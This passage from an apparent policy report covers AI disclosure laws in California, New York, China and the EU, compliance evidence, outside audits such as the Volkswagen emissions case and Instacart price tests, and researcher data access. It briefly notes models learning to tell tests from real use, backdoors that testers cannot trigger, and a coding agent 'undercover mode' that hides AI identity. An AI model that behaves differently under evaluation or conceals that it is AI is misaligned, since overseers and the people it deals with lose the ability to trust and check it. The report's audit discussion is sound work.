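California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower than Article 50. It bans using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. A clear disclosure removes the liability. The Zurich accounts wouldn't have broken this law just by arguing about social issues, because they weren't selling anything or campaigning. A ranking model wouldn't break it either, because the law covers only automated accounts that communicate with people.

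New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. If a business uses a customer's personal data to set an individual price by algorithm, it must display this sentence near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation. The act exempts some prices, including ride-hailing fares that use location data only to calculate the trip.

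The New York law covers an algorithm that customers never interact with directly, and the notice appears where they decide whether to buy. It doesn't show whether the price is higher or lower than other people's, or which data the algorithm used. A retailers' federation sued, arguing that the notice would make harmless discounts look sinister, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The federation had a point about the tone, but customers who see the notice can log out or switch devices to check whether the price changes.

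China has separate rules for feeds and generated content. Since March 2022, recommendation services have had to tell users conspicuously that they use algorithms, publish the algorithms' basic principles, and offer either a version that doesn't use personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. The feed rules come closer than the Digital Services Act to a plain requirement to tell people that an algorithm is in use.

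Since September 2025, Chinese services that generate content have also had to add both visible labels and hidden ones stored in the file. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and then tell viewers how strong the evidence is:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI | It may be AI-generated |
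| Neither, but other signs of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

The last row goes beyond the EU's rules, which only encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. It doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty, but it can wrongly flag honest uploaders. The rules it comes from also leave a gap at the source, because a service may provide a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

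### Whom companies must tell

The EU's rules treat the main routes of influence very differently:

| Route | Whom someone must tell | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The person using it | That it is AI | By the first interaction, and whenever the person asks |
| Feed | The platform's users | The main ranking parameters and any options | In the terms and conditions |
| Text suggestion | Usually nobody, though longer generated text needs a hidden mark | That the text is AI-generated | When someone checks for the mark |
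| Background model | Usually nobody, except people subject to a listed high-risk decision | That the organisation uses the system | From December 2027 |
| Supplied component | Not the public, but often the company that builds a general-purpose model into a product | Technical documentation | For integration into the product |
| Coding agent | People it deals with directly, unless the AI is obvious | That it is AI, and for whom it acts | By the first interaction |

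The table simplifies some of these duties. For instance, under Article 50 of the amended act, the supplier of an ordinary open-source component doesn't have to tell anyone about it if the component isn't itself an AI system. If the makers of Dana's email program download a model that sorts messages, the model's developer has no duty to inform her. The email company becomes responsible for the finished system, but the interaction duty doesn't apply to that system either, because it is a filter. Both companies can therefore comply fully without telling Dana about the model.

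The rules make a similar distinction for coding agents. An agent that answers a maintainer's questions on GitHub must identify itself, but the code it submits needs no mark. If a developer submits the code and answers the questions personally, the maintainer isn't dealing directly with AI. Anthropic's "undercover mode" might therefore have been lawful for employees who reviewed and submitted the work themselves. Commit messages are a less clear case, because they are prose written for people but also part of a software project's record.

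### Whether to label more

The strongest reason to extend these duties is that people can't refuse, question or complain about a system they don't know exists. Under the AI Act, anyone who suspects a breach of Article 50 can complain to an authority, but people who don't know a system is there have little reason to suspect one. A notice could also help people spot a harm sooner, even if labels do little to make messages less persuasive.

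The main drawback is label fatigue. Dana encountered AI twelve times in a day, and at that rate a notice each time would add up to 4,380 a year. She would soon dismiss them unread, as many people dismiss cookie banners, and might then miss an important one. The Commission asks providers to adapt their notices to the context to avoid this "banner blindness". For most chatbots it considers one prominent notice enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as health advice or AI companions.

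Incomplete labelling can also mislead. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people thought the false headlines without one were more accurate than when no headlines carried warnings. Similarly, if most AI-written text were labelled, readers might assume that unlabelled AI text was written by people, which would help anyone who ignored the rules.

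A general disclosure duty would also need a workable definition of AI. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which excludes simple fixed rules. Under that definition, a phone that sets its screen brightness by a formula needs no label, while one that learns its owner's preferences might, though the difference matters little to the owner. The definition would also exclude Boeing's MCAS, even though pilots needed to know about it.

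New York avoided this problem by regulating what the software does. Its law applies to any algorithm that uses personal data to set a price, whether or not it involves machine learning. Legislators could require a similar notice for software that withholds messages, rewrites a person's work or ranks political news. Such a notice would be more informative than "contains AI", and a spelling checker wouldn't need one. But legislators would have to anticipate each harmful use.

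Attackers won't comply with any of these laws. Whoever added OpenClaw to Cline's installer was already using a stolen token, and a fraudster who clones a relative's voice won't disclose it. This is a good reason not to rely on labels for security, but a weaker reason to reject labels in general, because many of the cases of undeclared AI in 2025 and 2026 came from identifiable companies, and a fine can influence a vendor pursuing its own interest.

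For everyday software, a settings page that lists every AI feature, with a switch for each, would probably be better than more pop-ups. It would cause little fatigue because people would see it only when they looked for it. But it wouldn't help someone who had no reason to look, so people would still need a notice at the time when AI is used in decisions about loans, jobs or prices.

### Evidence on compliance

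It is too early to judge Article 50, because the duty to tell people about chatbots has applied for only four months and generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Companies that break the article face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Commission's AI Office enforces the act for AI built into very large platforms and can inspect a company's premises and records. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the marking and labelling rules, and that those that don't sign it may face closer scrutiny.

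In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. The duty to mark didn't yet apply, so the others weren't breaking it.

Existing duties have also needed enforcement. The Digital Services Act requires Facebook and Instagram to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but a platform can offer that option and still make it tiresome to use. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the feed easier for Dutch users to choose and to stop the apps from switching them back to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal.

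Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to publish an audit for bias and notify the applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posts no notice may use no such tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law.

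The city's enforcement relied largely on complaints, and it received two in about two years. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to an audit published in December 2025. Rejected applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to think that software was involved, so employers that don't give notice may be the least likely to attract complaints.

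## Testing a system from outside

In an *outside audit*, people without access to a system's code test it using only its inputs and outputs. For example, job applicants often can't tell whether software rejected them, but a researcher can send an employer two applications that differ in one detail and compare the replies. This kind of test can reveal the effects of a component that no list, log or label mentions.

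### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose Dana suspects that her spam filter holds back messages that mention a competitor of the email program's maker. She could test this in four steps:

1. Write 200 ordinary business messages and make two versions of each, one naming the competitor and one naming an unrelated company.
2. Send them in random order from similar accounts to similar inboxes.
3. Count how often the filter stops each version.
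4. Do the same with some pairs of identical messages.

The identical pairs show how much the results vary by chance. A filter may treat two copies of a message differently because the vendor is trying out a new version on some users, or because the filter learned something from the first copy. If the filter gives different results for 4% of the identical pairs, then different results for 4% of the other pairs are no evidence of bias.

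Personalised systems are harder to test because two people's accounts differ in hundreds of ways. One solution is to create test accounts that are identical except for one detail, such as the age on the profile, and record what the platform shows each of them. Researchers control nearly everything in such a test, but a script that watches every video for 30 seconds doesn't behave much like a person, so the results may not show what real users see.

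Users can also donate data to researchers, by installing a browser extension that records their feed or by requesting a copy of their records from the company. This captures what real people saw, though volunteers may not be typical users. The researchers also haven't varied anything, so they will struggle to work out why two feeds differ. Piccardi and colleagues addressed this problem with an extension that reordered the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers.

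In a paired purchase, two or more people try to buy the same thing at the same time. American fair-housing groups have long used a similar method, sending Black and white applicants with matching finances to the same landlord. Paired purchases take a lot of organising, but the shoppers can use their real accounts, so the seller's software is unlikely to treat them differently from other customers.

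### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that detected when it was being tested, although their software was conventional, not AI. US regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where its wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. The software checked for signs of this procedure, including the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

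The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned a study from West Virginia University after noticing discrepancies in European test data, JD Supra reports. The university's researchers fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the team's tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither the equipment nor road driving in general could explain the Volkswagens' results.

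The 2014 study showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars that December to update their software. Californian regulators tested the updated cars and found only a limited improvement. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. About 482,000 cars sold in the US since 2008 were affected, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*.

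The researchers needed to test only a few cars because the effect was very large and every car of a given model ran much the same software. But they could not have forced Volkswagen to explain the results, because that took a regulator with the power to keep cars off the market.

Volkswagen's software could easily recognise the laboratory test because the test hardly varied and its details were public. Within days of accusing the company, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for such software and stop relying only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

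### The same groceries at different prices

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, bought the pricing-software firm Eversight in 2022. It told retailers on its website, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union tested what those shoppers were seeing.

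Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. Volunteers joined a video call for four of them and met in a conference room in Washington, D.C. for the fifth. In each test, they all chose the same store, added the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets at about the same time, and took screenshots of the prices. They chose pickup so that delivery wouldn't affect the price, and stopped before paying.

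Of the 437 people who took part, 193 submitted complete and correct evidence. Others had photographed the wrong size of cereal, chosen the wrong store or left products out. These were the main results:

| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Products with more than one price | 74% |
| Most prices for one product at one store | 5 |
| Average gap between a product's lowest and highest price, where prices differed | 13% |
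| Largest gap | 23% |
| Average variation in the total for a basket | About 7% |

In Seattle, for example, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. Some shoppers also saw different discounts on a product with the same final price. A box of crackers cost everyone $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

Losing more than half of the submissions matters less here than in a survey, because two correct screenshots are enough to prove that a store shows people different prices. But the losses and the unrepresentative sample of volunteers make it harder to estimate what share of customers saw each price.

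Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price variation could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends. A difference that large would require one household to keep getting the expensive basket while another kept getting the cheap one. If Instacart assigned prices at random and changed the groups between tests, much of the difference would average out over a year.

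### Instacart's reply and what followed

Instacart said the experiments were short, randomised tests run by ten retail partners, that they used no personal data, and that most customers saw the standard price. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case* (2025), it complained that the study had confused three practices: A/B tests, which show randomly chosen customers different prices; dynamic pricing, which follows supply and demand; and surveillance pricing, which uses personal data.

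Because the volunteers shopped at the same time, changes in supply and demand can't easily explain the differences in the prices they saw. Most volunteers also fell into a few groups with identical prices for every product, which fits Instacart's account of sorting customers into test groups. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender or income. This is consistent with random assignment, but the study was too small to rule out a modest link.

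The study came out on 9 December 2025. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was immediately ending all tests of product prices. It still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its pricing and complained that it had hidden the disclosure required by the state's algorithmic pricing law behind fine print. The law would not require a disclosure for a purely random price test, because such a test uses no personal data.

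The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, later began a wider inquiry. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Target, to explain within 45 days how they use personal data to set prices. The FTC had sent similar orders to consultancies and other intermediaries in 2024, but now says it learned nothing from them about actual pricing decisions.

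### How many people a test needs

Comparing groups of people takes a much larger sample than showing that prices differ, because two groups will always differ a little by chance. If the groups are the same size, each needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

people. Here p is the share of people with a certain outcome, such as seeing the higher price, and d is the smallest difference between the groups that the test should be able to detect. The formula assumes a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance, called the test's *power*, of detecting one that does. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations on a normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16.

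If about half of people have the outcome, p is 0.5 and the formula gives:

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 100 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.1 points | 4 million |

Detecting a difference half as large requires a sample four times as large. If the Instacart study had divided its 193 shoppers into two equal groups, the smallest difference it could have reliably detected in the share who saw a higher price would have been about 20 percentage points. This is only a rough guide, since the researchers also compared average prices over many products, which can reveal smaller differences.

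Small effects on many people are therefore the hardest to find. The hypothetical ranking system in the first section changed the choice of one user in 100,000 each day. Detecting a single day's effect would take 40 billion people per group, about five times the world's population. Over a year, the effect could add up to 0.365 percentage points. Detecting that would still take about 300,000 people per group, and one group would have to avoid the skewed ranking all year.

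The company that runs the system can measure effects that an outside researcher has no realistic chance of finding. A platform with 100 million users could put 40,000 people in each of two groups by including fewer than one user in 1,000, and large platforms run such experiments all the time.

Outsiders can partly avoid the difficulty of measuring how a system changes people by measuring what the system does instead. A feed that demotes posts about a strike may move them down by dozens of places, which researchers could detect with a few hundred test accounts even if the effect on each reader's opinions is tiny. The result wouldn't show how much harm the demotion caused. Researchers also shouldn't treat 10,000 posts seen by 20 accounts as 10,000 independent observations, because posts shown to the same account are likely to be similar.

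Testing many possible explanations also raises the risk of a false finding. An auditor who checks 20 unrelated characteristics, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is only random. Repeating the test with new accounts is the simplest protection.

### What the outputs can't show

An outside test can show that people are being treated differently without identifying which system is responsible. The screenshots from Target's stores did not show whether Target, Instacart or a food brand had set the prices. When the researchers asked the companies, Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing how much to add.

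A test usually can't show whether the component is AI, either. A random number generator and a short list of prices could have produced the same screenshots as Eversight's software. Whether the component is AI matters if a law applies only to AI, but it makes no difference to the shopper who pays more.

The most serious limitation is that a system may behave differently when it detects a test. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The app showed those officials cars that didn't exist. The deepfake apps that passed Apple's review similarly used a server to control which version each person saw.

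A developer can add a rule to a spam filter so that it detects when it is being tested, as Volkswagen did with the emissions software in its diesel cars. The filter won't detect tests without such a rule, but more capable AI systems may. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Even a realistic test is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

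The best way to keep a test from being recognised is to make it look like ordinary use. Donated data works well for this because there may be no test to recognise. The Instacart volunteers used normal customer accounts, but the company could easily have spotted dozens of people filling identical baskets at the same moment if it had been looking.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Researchers could answer some of these questions with data from inside the company. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the platform, and Article 40(4) covers other data, which according to the Weizenbaum Institute includes personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which would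 make up for much of the disadvantage of having smaller samples than the platforms.

The second route opened in late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported that regulators had not yet approved any, in a summary of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

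Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests, study a *systemic risk* such as harm to elections or children, and show that they can keep the data secure. They must apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data exists, because the catalogues that platforms must provide are still superficial, according to Bruns.

The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened and waited until 19 February for an answer. The request failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the regulator said the team had not proved its research status or explained its independence in enough detail. Strict checks are reasonable for data about what people watched, but two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience alone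 doesn't explain the failure.

The route to public data is older and works somewhat better, although the Weizenbaum Institute describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data. The European Commission has enforced the duty to provide this access, for example by fining X and making commitments from AliExpress binding.

The Commission extended the law's reach in August 2026 by adding ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is listed as a search engine because the act has no category for chatbots. But Article 40 doesn't cover smaller services, firmware or email programs, so it wouldn't help anyone investigate Dana's spam filter.

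### Contracts and lawsuits

Outside the EU, researchers depend more on the data companies choose to share, and companies have been sharing less. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X withdrew free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

Collecting the data without permission carries legal risks. Platforms' terms of service commonly ban fake accounts and automated copying, which test-account studies need. In the US, a group of academics wanted to create fictitious profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. They feared prosecution under an anti-hacking law, so they sued the government. In 2020 a federal judge concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms was not in itself a crime under that law. The ruling doesn't bind other courts or stop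 a company from closing researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

Companies have both blocked outside researchers and sued them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers, saying it was protecting users' privacy. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical reports based partly on data copied from the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can deter a university department that has no budget for lawyers.
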